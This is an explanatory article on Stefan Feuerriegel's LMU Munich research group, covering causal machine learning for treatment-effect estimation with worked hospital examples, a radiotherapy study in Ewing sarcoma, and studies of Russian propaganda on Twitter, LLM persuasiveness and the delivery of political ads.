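# Stefan Feuerriegel's research group in Munich: causal machine learning, social media and human–AI decisions

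## The Munich research group and why it separates prediction from cause

Causal machine learning estimates how an outcome would change under a different action. An ordinary predictive model uses a patient's record to estimate the chance that the patient survives. A causal model estimates that chance both with and without a treatment, and a doctor deciding whether to treat needs the difference between the two. Stefan Feuerriegel, a professor at LMU Munich (Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität München), leads a research group that builds causal methods for medicine, business and public policy. The group also studies propaganda, political advertising and AI persuasion, and runs experiments on people who work with AI. In 2026 it began applying its causal methods to language models.

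### The group and its setting

Feuerriegel received a doctorate in information systems from the University of Freiburg in 2015 and was an assistant professor at ETH Zurich before moving to Munich. According to LMU Munich, he now heads the Institute of Artificial Intelligence in Management and belongs to both the School of Management and the Faculty of Mathematics, Informatics and Statistics. The group's research reflects both fields, ranging from proofs about estimators to field studies of social media. The university puts the group's grants at more than €5.5 million and lists Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon among its corporate supporters. This support is relevant because the group also evaluates language models. The institute's team page, *Science is a team effort*, lists twenty doctoral candidates, five of them in industry.

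Feuerriegel is also a principal investigator at the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), a joint institute of LMU and the Technical University of Munich (TUM). It began in August 2018 as one of six national competence centres for AI, and TUM's *Munich Center for Machine Learning* describes it as a permanent facility. The federal research ministry and the state of Bavaria fund it. More than 70 principal investigators and associates and over 350 junior members work in eleven research areas, which MCML groups under three headings: the foundations of machine learning; perception, vision and language; and applications to particular domains.

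MCML's mission, as given in its *About*, is to bring leading researchers together, strengthen expertise in AI and make the results available to science and industry. It does not present itself as a centre for responsible or trustworthy AI, though a guide to its research lists "Interpretability and Trustworthy AI" and "Ethics and Law in AI" among about thirty topics. Individual members do work on these questions. MCML's *News* for October 2026 includes a best paper award to Benjamin Lange, one of the principal investigators, for work on AI alignment and fiduciary obligation. MCML's *Research Group Stefan Feuerriegel* refers to "responsible and ethical AI applications" as Feuerriegel's own aim.

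Feuerriegel is a fellow of the national Zuse Schools programme, which includes the Konrad Zuse School of Excellence in Reliable AI. LMU and TUM run the school together, with funding from the German Academic Exchange Service (DAAD), to train master's students and doctoral researchers. Its three fields of application are algorithmic decision-making, medicine and robotics, according to LMU Munich's *Konrad Zuse School of Excellence in Reliable AI (relAI)*, and the training covers safety, security and privacy.

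In November 2024 the federal research ministry awarded almost €2 million over three years to CausalNet, a project to build causality into machine learning. Feuerriegel is its spokesperson, and his partners are at TUM, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Helmholtz AI and a company, Economic AI. According to LMU Munich's *New collaborative projects* (2024), the project plans to develop methods for data with very many variables, produce theoretical results on when those methods work, apply them in business and the public sector, and release open-source software. The announcement also attributes ChatGPT's factual errors to the lack of causality in current models. This is a much broader claim than the one the group argues for in its papers, and the announcement offers no evidence for it.

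### Two crystal balls

MCML's short film *Beyond Prediction* (2025) opens with the line "A good prediction is rarely a good decision". In it, Feuerriegel says a decision-maker needs two crystal balls, "one for each possible action". A manager with a single forecast has an estimate of future sales, but not of what sales would be at a different price.

Kern, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2025) made the full argument in *Algorithms for reliable decision-making need causal reasoning*, a five-page Comment in *Nature Computational Science* that contains reasoning and examples but no new data. Christoph Kern, a statistician at LMU, is the first of its eight authors, who include Feuerriegel. They start by observing that a decision changes the outcome it concerns. A doctor prescribes a drug to lower the risk of death, and a city retimes its traffic lights to shorten queues. Afterwards, only the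 outcome of the chosen action is recorded. If a treated patient recovers, nobody can observe whether the same patient would have recovered untreated. Comparing actions therefore requires assumptions that connect the recorded outcomes to the missing ones.

In standard statistical notation, A is the treatment, with A = 1 for patients who receive it and A = 0 for those who do not, and Y is the outcome, here survival. Each patient has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with treatment and Y(0) without it. No one can compute the effect on that patient, Y(1) − Y(0), because only one of the two outcomes is ever observed. Averages are easier to estimate. The average treatment effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], is the mean difference across a whole population. The conditional average treatment effect (CATE), E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x], is the mean difference among patients who share the recorded characteristics x, such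 as age or severity of illness. A predictive model instead estimates E[Y | X = x], the average outcome of such patients under whatever mixture of treatments their doctors chose.

That mixture is a problem in observational data, where nobody assigned the treatment at random. Doctors tend to treat the patients who most need it, so the severity of illness affects both who gets the treatment and who survives. This makes severity a confounder.

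### A worked example

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill and half mildly ill. The numbers are invented.

| Patients | Treated | Untreated | Difference in survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (500) | 200 of 400 survive (50%) | 40 of 100 survive (40%) | +10 points |
| Mild (500) | 80 of 100 survive (80%) | 320 of 400 survive (80%) | 0 points |
| All (1,000) | 280 of 500 survive (56%) | 360 of 500 survive (72%) | −16 points |

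The treatment raises survival by 10 points for severe patients and has no effect on mild ones. The two groups are equally large, so the average treatment effect is (10 + 0) / 2 = 5 points, even though the treatment seems to lower survival by 16 points in the bottom row.

The bottom row is misleading because the treated patients were sicker before treatment. If all 500 of them had gone untreated, about 160 of the severe cases and 80 of the mild ones would have survived, or 48%. Treatment raised that to 56%, a gain of 8 points. The patients whom doctors left untreated had a survival rate of 72%, which is 24 points above 48% entirely because they were less ill. The observed difference of −16 points is the 8-point gain from treatment minus this 24-point gap.

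Many of the group's methods build on another way to reach the right answer, which uses the propensity score, the probability of receiving the treatment given the recorded characteristics. Here it is 0.8 for severe patients and 0.2 for mild ones. This method weights each treated patient by one divided by the propensity score, so a treated mild patient, who is rare, counts five times and a treated severe patient counts 1.25 times. The 280 treated survivors then represent 200 × 1.25 + 80 × 5 = 650 survivors in a population of 1,000. For untreated patients, the weight is one divided by the probability of going untreated, which gives 40 × 5 + 320 × 1.25 = 600 survivors. The survival rate is therefore 65% with treatment and 60% without, again a difference of 5 percentage points.

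Both calculations are arithmetic, but interpreting them causally requires assumptions about how the records arose. One is consistency without interference: the survival recorded for a treated patient is that patient's Y(1), and it does not depend on who else received the treatment. This would fail if treated patients filled the intensive care beds and so reduced other patients' chances of survival. Another assumption, overlap, is that every kind of patient has some chance of each treatment, so the propensity score lies strictly between 0 and 1. If doctors had treated all 500 severe patients, there would be no records of untreated severe patients, and the 10-point figure could not be calculated. The actual figure depends on only 100 untreated people.

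Unconfoundedness is usually the hardest of these to defend. It requires the recorded variables to include every confounder, so that among patients of equal severity, the choice of treatment is unrelated to their prospects. If doctors gave the treatment to the fitter patients among the severe cases, part of the 10 points would reflect fitness. If the hospital had never recorded severity, an analyst could calculate only the −16.

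More data would not help that analyst, because a million patients in the same proportions would yield −16 again, with a smaller margin of error. Kern and colleagues distinguish identifiability, which is whether the data and the assumptions determine the true effect, from what they call estimatability, which is whether a finite sample is good enough to calculate it, given noise and a model that may have the wrong form. Identifiability has to come first, because without it even a precise estimate is of the wrong quantity. In their example from public policy, governments hold large files on who received which kind of help, but the files rarely contain the detailed reasons for caseworkers' decisions.

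The cleanest remedy is to randomise. If a coin toss decides who gets the treatment, severity and every other characteristic, recorded or not, are balanced on average between the two groups. Natural experiments, such as a policy that reaches some regions before others, can sometimes serve instead. Effects are also easier to estimate when an algorithm chooses its own actions by a known rule, as a traffic controller does when it keeps adjusting its signals and measuring the queues. Most systems for high-stakes decisions have none of these advantages and learn from records of past practice.

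### When prediction is enough

Some decisions don't require causal methods because they don't affect the outcome being predicted. Carrying an umbrella does not change the chance of rain, so a forecast is enough to decide whether to take one. Kern and colleagues give hospital discharge as a medical example because, in their view, it typically does not change the course of the underlying disease. This may not hold for patients who lose monitoring or nursing when they go home. Kern and colleagues also grant that models built without causal thinking may perform well, and that such models may be enough for music recommendations or marketing offers, where errors do little harm.

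Another advantage of prediction is that researchers can test it by leaving some patients out of the training data, forecasting their outcomes and counting the errors. They can't test an estimated treatment effect this way because one potential outcome is always missing for each patient. Kern and colleagues acknowledge that the usual substitutes are simulations and partly artificial datasets. A causal estimate based on a false assumption can also do harm. In a marketing example from Kern and colleagues, a firm wrongly assumes that it has accounted for customers' motivation and the season. It credits a promotion with the whole rise in sales, and trusts the result more because it is labelled "causal".

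They answer that a decision rule based on prediction already contains unstated causal assumptions. For example, a hospital might treat everyone whose predicted risk of death exceeds some threshold. This is sensible only if the hospital knows how much the treatment helps at each level of risk. In the worked example, the rule would succeed because the severely ill patients are both at the highest risk and the only ones who benefit. If the treatment had helped only the mildly ill patients, the same rule would have given it to the wrong people, however accurate the predictions were.

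The forecasts may also mislead. A model trained on the invented records to predict survival from severity would give severe patients a 48% chance of survival, because 240 of the 500 survived. Most of those 500 received the treatment, and without it the chance is 40%. A hospital that used the model to decide who could safely go untreated would therefore understate the risk of death by 8 percentage points. Kern and colleagues warn of this error in models trained on past decisions. Using a model can also introduce new errors, as when drivers change their routes in response to retimed traffic lights and the old data no longer describe the traffic.

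This seems right, since anyone who acts on a forecast needs some belief about what the action will do. But that belief need not come from a causal machine-learning model. A randomised trial may already have supplied it, and a good risk forecast combined with the trial's result could then be enough. The paper calls causal reasoning "necessary, but not sufficient" for reliable decisions. That is a weaker requirement than causal machine learning, though publicity tends to blur the distinction. The word "rarely" in the film's opening line is also stronger than anything in the paper, which contains no count of how often good predictions lead to bad decisions.

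The advice for high-stakes settings such as medical treatment raises a harder problem. Kern and colleagues regard a causal approach as mandatory in these settings, but they also treat unverifiable causal assumptions as a "red flag" against deployment. Unconfoundedness can almost never be verified in observational data, because no one can inspect confounders that weren't recorded. Read strictly, the advice would rule out most causal models trained on hospital records as well as the predictive ones. Feuerriegel has been open about how much depends on what people put in. In MCML's *Causal AI in the Field of Diagnosis and Therapy* (2024), which accompanied a *Nature Medicine* article on treatment outcomes, he described his team as giving the machine "rules for recognizing the causal structure". To address this problem, the 2025 paper proposes calculating how far an estimate would move if hidden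 confounding of a given strength were present, instead of treating unconfoundedness as simply true or false.

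## Estimating treatment effects, from hidden confounders to pretrained models, 2023 to 2026

### Hidden confounders and ranges of effects

In the invented hospital records, doctors treated 80% of the severely ill patients, and the treatment raised these patients' survival by 10 percentage points. The 10-point figure is correct only if the records contain every confounder. In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst instead assumes a limit on the strength of any hidden confounder and calculates the range of effects that the limit allows, a form of partial identification. The approach dates from a 1959 study showing that hidden confounders could not explain away the effect of smoking on cancer.

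Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Sharp Bounds for Generalized Causal Sensitivity Analysis*, start from a common version called the marginal sensitivity model. It limits how far a hidden characteristic u can shift the odds of treatment, meaning the probability of treatment divided by the probability of no treatment. Write π(x) for the propensity score given the recorded characteristics x, and π(x, u) for the propensity given u as well. The model requires that

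1/Γ ≤ [π(x) / (1 − π(x))] × [(1 − π(x, u)) / π(x, u)] ≤ Γ

If Γ = 1, there is no hidden confounding. For the severe patients, a propensity of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. If Γ = 2, each severe patient's true odds lie between 2 to 1 and 8 to 1, so the true propensity lies between 0.67 and 0.89.

Under the same limit, any hidden type of patient can be at most twice as common among treated patients as among untreated ones, or the reverse. Half of the treated severe patients survived, so between 25% and 75% of the untreated ones would have survived with treatment. Across all 500 severe patients, survival with treatment is then between 45% and 55%. Of the untreated patients, 40% survived, so between 20% and 70% of the treated ones would have survived without treatment, and overall survival without treatment is between 24% and 64%. The effect of 10 points is now a range from −19 to +31 points, without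 allowing for chance. Most of the width comes from survival without treatment, which the hospital observed in only a fifth of these patients.

An analyst can also find the smallest Γ at which the range includes zero, which is 1.25 here. A hidden factor that moved the odds of treatment from 4 to as low as 3.2 or as high as 5 could account for the whole benefit.

A range is "sharp" if no narrower one is compatible with both the data and the limit. Other researchers had already derived sharp ranges for a single yes-or-no treatment. Frauen and colleagues extended them to continuous treatments such as doses, to several treatments at once and to effects that pass through an intermediate variable. In a simulation with a continuous treatment, their ranges were barely narrower than those of an earlier method (1.25 against 1.27 at Γ = 2), but took 0.4 seconds to compute instead of 137.

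In an example with real data, they estimated how stay-home orders in the COVID-19 pandemic affected case growth other than by reducing mobility, which they measured from telephone movements. The estimated range stayed below zero for any Γ under 6. The result therefore looks very robust to hidden factors that influence both the orders and mobility, the only ones Γ limits. The method assumes that no hidden factor influences both mobility and case growth, but public fear of infection could easily do so.

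### A workflow for medical data

Researchers cannot determine the right value of Γ from a dataset. In *Causal machine learning for predicting treatment outcomes* (2024), Feuerriegel, Frauen and colleagues suggest judging it against known causes of the disease, such as age. An effect is more credible if a hidden factor would have to be much stronger than age to remove it. This requires already knowing the important causes, and they concede that researchers do not always know them.

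Their article, published in *Nature Medicine*, sets out steps for medical researchers, who begin by defining the treatment, the outcome and the relevant patient characteristics, and drawing a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The graph prevents some errors that can arise from using a predictive model. Suppose a doctor advises a patient to stop smoking and wants to know how the risk of diabetes will change. A model that uses both smoking and body mass index would compare the patient with a non-smoker of the same weight, but quitting may change the patient's weight.

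Researchers then choose what to estimate. A regulator comparing a new drug with standard care may need only the average effect, while a doctor may want the patient's expected outcome under each option. Researchers next consider the assumptions, choose an estimator and run robustness checks. Plotting the propensity scores shows which kinds of patient almost always or almost never received the treatment, and researchers may have to exclude these patients. In another check, they replace the real treatment with a random variable, and the estimated effect should fall to zero. Passing this check does not rule out hidden confounding, because the random variable is unrelated to the confounder.

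Feuerriegel and colleagues are fairly modest about the advantage of causal machine learning over classical statistics. It mostly answers the same questions with more flexible models, which need larger samples. When samples are small, the group often prefers linear regression.

### The doubly robust learner

The simplest way to estimate a CATE is to train one model of outcomes for treated patients, μ1(X), and another for untreated patients, μ0(X), and subtract. Any error in either model then passes directly into the effect. The doubly robust learner, which predates the group's own work, adds a correction based on the propensity score. It gives each patient the value

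μ1(X) − μ0(X) + (A − π(X))(Y − μ_A(X)) / (π(X)(1 − π(X)))

where μ_A(X) is the predicted outcome under the treatment that the patient actually received. Take a severely ill patient from the hospital example who received the treatment and survived. The models predict survival of 0.5 with treatment and 0.4 without, and the propensity is 0.8. The value is 0.1 + (1 − 0.8)(1 − 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.2) = 0.1 + 0.625 = 0.725. The same calculation for the other severe patients gives:

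| Severe patients | Number | Value for each |
|---|---|---|
| Treated, survived | 200 | 0.725 |
| Treated, died | 200 | −0.525 |
| Untreated, survived | 40 | −2.9 |
| Untreated, died | 60 | 2.1 |

None of these values is a believable effect for one person, since survival cannot fall by 290 percentage points, but their average over the 500 patients is exactly 0.10. The learner therefore trains another model that regresses the values on X, and its predictions are the estimated CATEs.

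The correction is useful when one of the earlier models is wrong. Suppose the outcome model overestimates survival with treatment as 0.6. Subtraction then gives an effect of 20 points, but the doubly robust values still average 10 because the correction uses the patients' actual outcomes. They also average 10 if the outcome models are right and the propensity is wrongly estimated as 0.5. If both errors occur, the estimate is 4 points. Because the method divides by propensities, a few patients who received an unusual treatment can dominate the result, as the untreated patients in the table suggest. A hidden confounder can also still bias the result, because it can bias the outcome models and the propensity model together.

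### Accurate estimates and good decisions

A common way to use a CATE is to treat everyone for whom it is positive. In *Treatment effect estimation for optimal decision-making*, Frauen, Melnychuk and colleagues (2025) prove that, under this rule, the most accurate available estimate can produce worse decisions than a less accurate one.

Suppose, for example, that a treatment changes survival by −1, −1 and +8 points in three equally large age groups, and that the hospital wants a straight-line formula that doctors can understand. The best-fitting line gives −2.5, +2 and +6.5. It wrongly predicts a benefit for the middle group, so the hospital treats patients whom the treatment harms. A line through −5, −0.5 and +4 fits worse overall, but it leads the hospital to treat only the group that benefits, which raises the average gain across all patients from 2.3 to 2.7 points. Ordinary training favours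 the first line partly because it comes closer to the +8, although the hospital would treat that group under either line.

Frauen and colleagues show that for any neural network of fixed size there is some true pattern of effects that causes this problem. If the model can represent the true effects, the problem disappears. Their remedy is to train the estimate g(X) to minimise

(1 − γ) E[(τ(X) − g(X))²] − γ E[1(g(X) > 0) τ(X)]

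Here τ(X) is the true CATE, which they replace with values such as the doubly robust ones. The left-hand term penalises inaccuracy, and the right-hand term rewards treating people who benefit, because 1(g(X) > 0) equals 1 when the rule assigns treatment and 0 otherwise. The user sets γ between 0 and 1 to balance the two terms.

They tested the method on records of an email marketing campaign with 64,000 customers. The estimated response rate was 14.50% under the original mailing policy, 17.38% with an ordinary effect estimate and 18.05% with γ = 0.98. The paper's text gives 24.45% as the improvement over the ordinary estimate, but in its table that figure is the improvement over the original policy. The improvement over the ordinary estimate is about 4%, so most of the benefit in this example came from estimating effects at all.

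Outside the group, Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021) had gone further, arguing in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* that choosing the best treatment for each person does not require accurate or unbiased effect estimates. For instance, if people with larger effects are also more likely to select the treatment, confounding may distort the size of the effects without changing their order. Knowing the order could be enough for a firm with a fixed number of coupons to send. It is less helpful in medicine, where a doctor has to weigh the size of the benefit against side effects, and nobody can confirm from the records that the order is correct.

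### Networks trained on simulated data

All the methods described above require researchers to train new models for each dataset. Prior-data fitted networks remove this step. *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Ma, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called CausalFM, which learns entirely from simulated data.

In each round of training, a program draws random equations for how patients' characteristics arise, how these influence the treatment, and how both influence the outcome. It generates a dataset in which each case has only one recorded outcome, as in a real hospital. It then computes the true effect for some test cases by setting the treatment to 1 and to 0 in the same equations. The network receives the dataset and the characteristics of a test case, and outputs a probability distribution for the effect. Training adjusts the network to assign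 more probability to the true effect. Training took about 24 hours on one Nvidia A100 processor. Afterwards, a user can enter a complete new dataset, much like a prompt to a language model, and get estimates without any change to the network's weights.

On ten simulated datasets, CausalFM had an average error of 0.515, compared with 0.557 for CausalPFN, a similar network from another team, and 0.563 for the best conventional method. The standard deviations were between 0.15 and 0.20, so these results are weak evidence that CausalFM is more accurate, but better evidence that a network can match conventional methods without retraining. Despite its theoretical advantages, the doubly robust learner had a larger error (0.765) than subtracting one outcome model's predictions from another's (0.661). Ma and colleagues evaluated all the methods on synthetic or partly synthetic data and leave tests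 in real randomised experiments to future work.

The network also needs the same assumptions as other methods. Ma and colleagues prove that if the simulations include cases that violate the assumptions needed to identify the effect, the estimates will in general stay wrong however much data the user supplies. They therefore design separate simulations for different situations. One assumes there are no hidden confounders. Another allows them but requires an instrumental variable, which affects the outcome only by influencing the treatment. The user has to know which situation applies, and Ma and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis if the user is unsure.

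Even when the assumptions hold, the choice of simulations can bias the result. In *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026) examined the training data of CausalFM, CausalPFN and TabPFN, a general-purpose network for tables. Balazadeh also led the work on CausalPFN, so this is partly the developers' own criticism. The team drew 512 datasets of 10,000 cases from each network's simulations and measured the recorded confounding, defined as the average treatment effect minus the raw difference between treated and untreated cases. In the hospital example this is 5 − (−16) = 21 points, or 0.44 standard deviations of the outcome, but in the simulations it clustered around zero.

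Training a network on such data effectively builds in an assumption that confounding is small. Given records like the hospital's, the network may keep its estimate too close to the misleading raw difference. More data should eventually correct this, but perhaps too slowly for the stated uncertainty to be reliable. Melnychuk and colleagues could not calculate the size of the bias for these networks. They also could not test CausalFM as an estimator of average effects, because its output does not separate uncertainty about the effect from ordinary variation between cases. The evidence about CausalFM therefore concerns its training data, not a measured error.

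Their correction reuses the doubly robust formula. They draw many plausible versions of the outcome and propensity models from the network and add the correction term to the average effect each version implies. They compared the resulting uncertainty with that of a standard doubly robust estimator on 77 benchmark datasets, with ten runs each. Among four versions of TabPFN, the two corrected ones came closest to the standard estimator in 33% and 38% of runs, and the two uncorrected ones in 15% and 14%. Results for CausalPFN were mixed, and at one setting the uncorrected version came closest in 54% of runs. Melnychuk and colleagues attribute this partly to the benchmark, whose levels of confounding resemble those in the networks' training data.

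In a separate simulation, the corrected estimates matched the standard estimator slightly less well when there were more than about 1,000 training cases. Melnychuk and colleagues attribute this to TabPFN's poor estimates of propensities near 0 and 1, and conclude that current networks are mainly useful for medium-sized datasets. A hospital with a very large dataset would currently do better with a conventional doubly robust estimator.

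### Radiotherapy for Ewing sarcoma

Ewing sarcoma is a rare cancer of bone and soft tissue that mostly affects children and young adults. Patients receive chemotherapy together with surgery, radiotherapy or both. Earlier studies had found no average benefit from adding radiotherapy to surgery, but that average could hide benefit for some patients and harm for others. In *Treatment Effect Heterogeneity of Radiotherapy in Localized Ewing Sarcoma*, Heesen, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences among 1,501 patients from two trials, EURO-E.W.I.N.G. 99 and Ewing 2008. Of these, 719 had surgery and radiotherapy, and 782 had surgery alone.

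They used causal survival forests, which average many decision trees. In a causal forest, each tree splits the patients into groups whose treatment effects differ as much as possible. The survival version also accounts for patients whose follow-up ended early. The outcome was event-free survival over five years, roughly the time a patient lives without the cancer returning or progressing.

The predicted effect of adding radiotherapy ranged from a loss of 0.7 years to a gain of 1.0 year. About 290 patients (19.4%) had a predicted gain of at least six months, which Heesen and colleagues considered clinically meaningful. In the quarter of patients with the highest predicted benefit, radiotherapy was associated with a 40% lower hazard, or rate of events (hazard ratio 0.60, 95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.85). In the quarter with the lowest predicted benefit, it was associated with a 53% higher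 hazard (1.53, interval 1.06 to 2.20).

The comparison of quarters is much stronger evidence than the range of predictions. Noisy estimates spread out even when every patient has the same effect, and Feuerriegel and colleagues warned in 2024 that point estimates can give a false impression of variation. The intervals for the two quarters do not overlap. If they are treated as separate samples, the ratio between their hazard ratios is about 2.6, with an interval of very roughly 1.5 to 4.2. Heesen and colleagues also used repeated cross-validation, in which a model makes predictions for patients left out of its training, which reduces the risk that the forest fitted chance patterns.

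Confounding is a more serious concern. The two trials randomised drug regimens but left the local treatment to doctors, so their data on radiotherapy are observational. An older trial shows how this could mislead. *Survival is influenced by approaches to local treatment of Ewing sarcoma* analysed 647 patients whom British and German groups had randomised between chemotherapies. Of the German patients, 59% had both surgery and radiotherapy, compared with 18% of the British ones. The British patients had a 44% higher risk of an event (interval 10% to 89%), even after adjustment for age, metastases, tumour site, tissue type and local treatment. Nationality was therefore linked to both treatment choice and survival in ways the recorded variables did not explain. A model without information on country or hospital could wrongly attribute the effects of better care to radiotherapy.

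If such a bias were the same for all patients, it would shift the hazard ratios in both quarters but leave the difference between them, and Fernández-Loría and Provost's argument about order would help. But doctors' reasons for choosing radiotherapy probably vary with the tumour's site and response to chemotherapy, so the bias may vary too. An earlier analysis by Heesen, Ranft and colleagues (2023) found that patients who responded poorly to chemotherapy benefitted from added radiotherapy. This fits the idea that effects differ, but it is not independent confirmation because the analysis used patients from Ewing 2008.

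Feuerriegel and colleagues proposed safeguards in 2024 that address several of these problems. They recommend a preregistered analysis plan, because searching through many patient characteristics is likely to produce false positives and tempts researchers to report only the positive results. They also recommend sensitivity analysis for hidden confounding, comparison with randomised evidence and, where possible, a new randomised trial. A new trial matters most for one 2026 finding, that patients whose surgeons had not removed a wide margin around the tumour did not benefit from radiotherapy. Heesen and colleagues say this challenges current practice. Their simulation suggests that following the model's recommendations could improve event-free survival, but it is based on the same records and is subject to any confounding in them, so it would be premature to withhold radiotherapy from these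 patients based on the model alone.

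## Propaganda, political advertising and persuasion, 2023 to 2026

Hidden confounding is at least as hard to rule out in politics as in medicine. Ballots are secret, platforms release only part of their data, and campaigns choose where to advertise, much as doctors choose whom to treat. Most of the group's studies of politics on social media are therefore observational, and its experiments mainly test remedies.

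### Russian propaganda on Twitter

Within a week of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the hashtag #IStandWithRussia was trending on Twitter. In *Russian propaganda on social media during the 2022 invasion of Ukraine*, Geissler, Bär and colleagues (2022) measured who shared pro-Russian messages and how widely they spread. They collected messages from February to July 2022 containing this hashtag or one of three similar ones. Journalists and opponents of the war used the hashtags too, so the team discarded messages from 44 Western news outlets and any message that also contained one of 19 anti-Russian hashtags. This left 349,455 messages from 132,131 accounts, and 72% of the messages were retweets.

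Paid annotators judged a sample of 100 messages, and their majority verdict agreed only moderately with the filter's (Cohen's kappa 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Excluding the messages that annotators found neutral or unclear raised kappa to 0.70.

To find bots (accounts run by software), the team used Botometer, a classifier that scores an account on its profile, contacts and language. It returned scores for 62.5% of the accounts, and 20.3% of those scored above 0.5, the usual threshold for a bot. These accounts posted 20.8% of the original messages and 25.7% of the retweets, so they amplified other people's messages somewhat out of proportion to their number, but humans rarely retweeted them.

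The study's check on Botometer, which earlier research had found accurate, is not reassuring. It compares Botometer with Bot Sentinel, a classifier that looks for a wider range of disruptive accounts. Among 2,661 accounts that both could score, Botometer flagged 25.3% and Bot Sentinel 26.5%, which Geissler and colleagues take as support for the overall share. But the two agreed on only 61.9% of individual accounts, about the same as the 61.6% expected if each had flagged its share at random.

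The estimated reach of 14.4 million users should also be read with care, because it counts everyone who followed an account that posted a pro-Russian message, whether or not they saw the message. About two-thirds of the messages appeared between 2 and 4 March, around the United Nations vote deploring the invasion. The team collected pro-Ukrainian messages in the same way and found 28 times as many. Original pro-Ukrainian messages received an average of 6.6 retweets each, compared with 3.4 for pro-Russian ones.

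Geissler and colleagues conclude that a coordinated Russian campaign targeted countries such as India and South Africa, which abstained in the vote. The timing supports this conclusion, as does a burst of new bot accounts when the invasion began. The geography is weaker evidence. Bots made up 24.2% of the pro-Russian accounts in India, but 28.6% of the pro-Ukrainian ones there and 23.9% of the pro-Russian accounts in the United States, which voted for the resolution. The data do not identify who ran the accounts. The study is also descriptive, so it cannot show that the messages changed anyone's opinion, as Geissler and colleagues acknowledge.

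### The dispute over AI-generated disinformation

In November 2023 Feuerriegel and six co-authors published the comment *Research can help to tackle AI-generated disinformation* in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They warned that generative AI makes realistic disinformation easy to produce and hard for people to detect, which may undermine public trust. Some familiar ways of judging whether online information is reliable may also stop working.

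Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier had argued the opposite a month earlier in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They considered fears about generative AI overblown because supply was never the main limit on misinformation. False content is already plentiful, and a small minority of people consume most of it. They expected better fakes to add little, since producers could already make convincing content and often did not need to. They also doubted that personalised messages would persuade many more people, since political targeting has had limited effects.

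The Twitter data fit this view fairly well. Humans wrote most of the pro-Russian messages, and the bots had little success in getting humans to share theirs. Lowering the cost of producing text would not have made humans more willing to share the bots' messages.

The two sides also differ over how persuasive AI-written messages are to the people who read them. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders. The studies had 17,422 participants and yielded 12 estimates, on subjects including vaccination, policy and propaganda. The pooled difference was a negligible 0.02 standard deviations in favour of AI (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). Because the studies were experiments, this comparison can support a causal claim about the messages that participants read.

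Results varied a good deal between studies. When Hölbling and colleagues considered the model, format and topic together, these factors accounted for 82% of the variation, and conversations seemed much more persuasive than single messages. But they estimated six coefficients from 12 results, and they warn that the analysis may be overfitted. It also ranks GPT-3 above the more capable GPT-4, which is hard to believe. GPT-4 was the only model family tested in both formats, and its conversations were about politics while its single messages were about health, so the data cannot show whether the format or the topic made the difference.

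The finding that models are as persuasive as humans supports part of the 2023 warning. Human persuaders change some minds, and a model that matches them can produce thousands of messages at almost no cost.

The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the newest model included was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Two larger sets of experiments by other teams appeared that December. In *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues reported on almost 77,000 people who discussed political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasive effect by up to 51%, and prompting increased it by up to 27%, while personalisation and larger models mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In *Nature*, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk with a model that supported one of the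 two leading candidates. The conversations shifted preferences more than video advertisements typically do.

These results make it hard to argue that AI persuasion is negligible, although the small benefit from personalisation supports Simon, Altay and Mercier. The results also don't refute their argument about attention, because the researchers recruited people to read or talk, whereas a propagandist has to find an audience first. The models in all these experiments are now well behind the best ones, so the finding that AI is about as persuasive as humans may be out of date.

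### How an algorithm changes an ad's audience

Political advertisers on Facebook and Instagram choose a target group, a budget and dates, but they don't fully control who in that group sees the ad. According to *The Cost of Reach*, a study of Dutch political ads, the platform sets prices through auctions and may deliver the ad to users it considers "relevant" without any instruction from the advertiser.

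Suppose, with invented numbers, that a party targets men and women equally and pays €1 per click. The platform predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women who see the ad will click, so showing it is worth 2 cents for a man and 1 cent for a woman. If the best rival offer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4 cents, the ad wins half of the auctions for men and a quarter of those for women, so two-thirds of its audience is male. The audience would also be two-thirds male if women were as likely to click as men but rival offers for them ranged up to 8 cents. In the first case, most early clicks come from men, which may strengthen the platform's prediction and increase the skew.

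Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Ad Delivery Algorithms*, directly tested the role of Facebook's ad delivery system. They ran ads that looked identical to users but partisan to Facebook's automatic classifier. Facebook still delivered them unevenly along political lines. Users' reactions could not have caused the difference, since they saw the same thing, so the experiment supports a causal claim about the delivery system.

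In the group's first advertising study, *Systematic discrepancies in the delivery of political ads on Facebook and Instagram* (2023, later published in *PNAS Nexus*), Bär, Pierri and colleagues looked for such effects in a real campaign. They analysed 81,549 ads from the 2021 German federal election. The ads cost €9.8 million and received 1.1 billion impressions (appearances on a screen). Of the ads, 72% targeted users by criteria beyond age, gender and general location, such as interests or employers.

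The team compared the age and gender of each party's intended and actual audiences. The far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) reached 12.9% more men than it had targeted. The Greens reached 5% more women and 8% fewer men than they had targeted, and every other party reached fewer women than intended. These differences match the parties' usual voters, as one would expect if the algorithm learned from past behaviour. They could also arise because some groups spend more time on the platforms.

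Bär and colleagues say that the algorithm favours populist parties. The AfD received 203 impressions per euro, compared with an average of 127 and 36 for the Greens. But some audiences cost more to reach, and the team notes that Green voters have above-average incomes. To allow for this, the team trained a model to predict impressions per euro from the targeting, the intended audience and the features of the ad. The AfD received only 2.8 more impressions per euro than predicted, about 2% of the average, while the liberal Free Democrats (FDP) received 12.8 more, or 10%.

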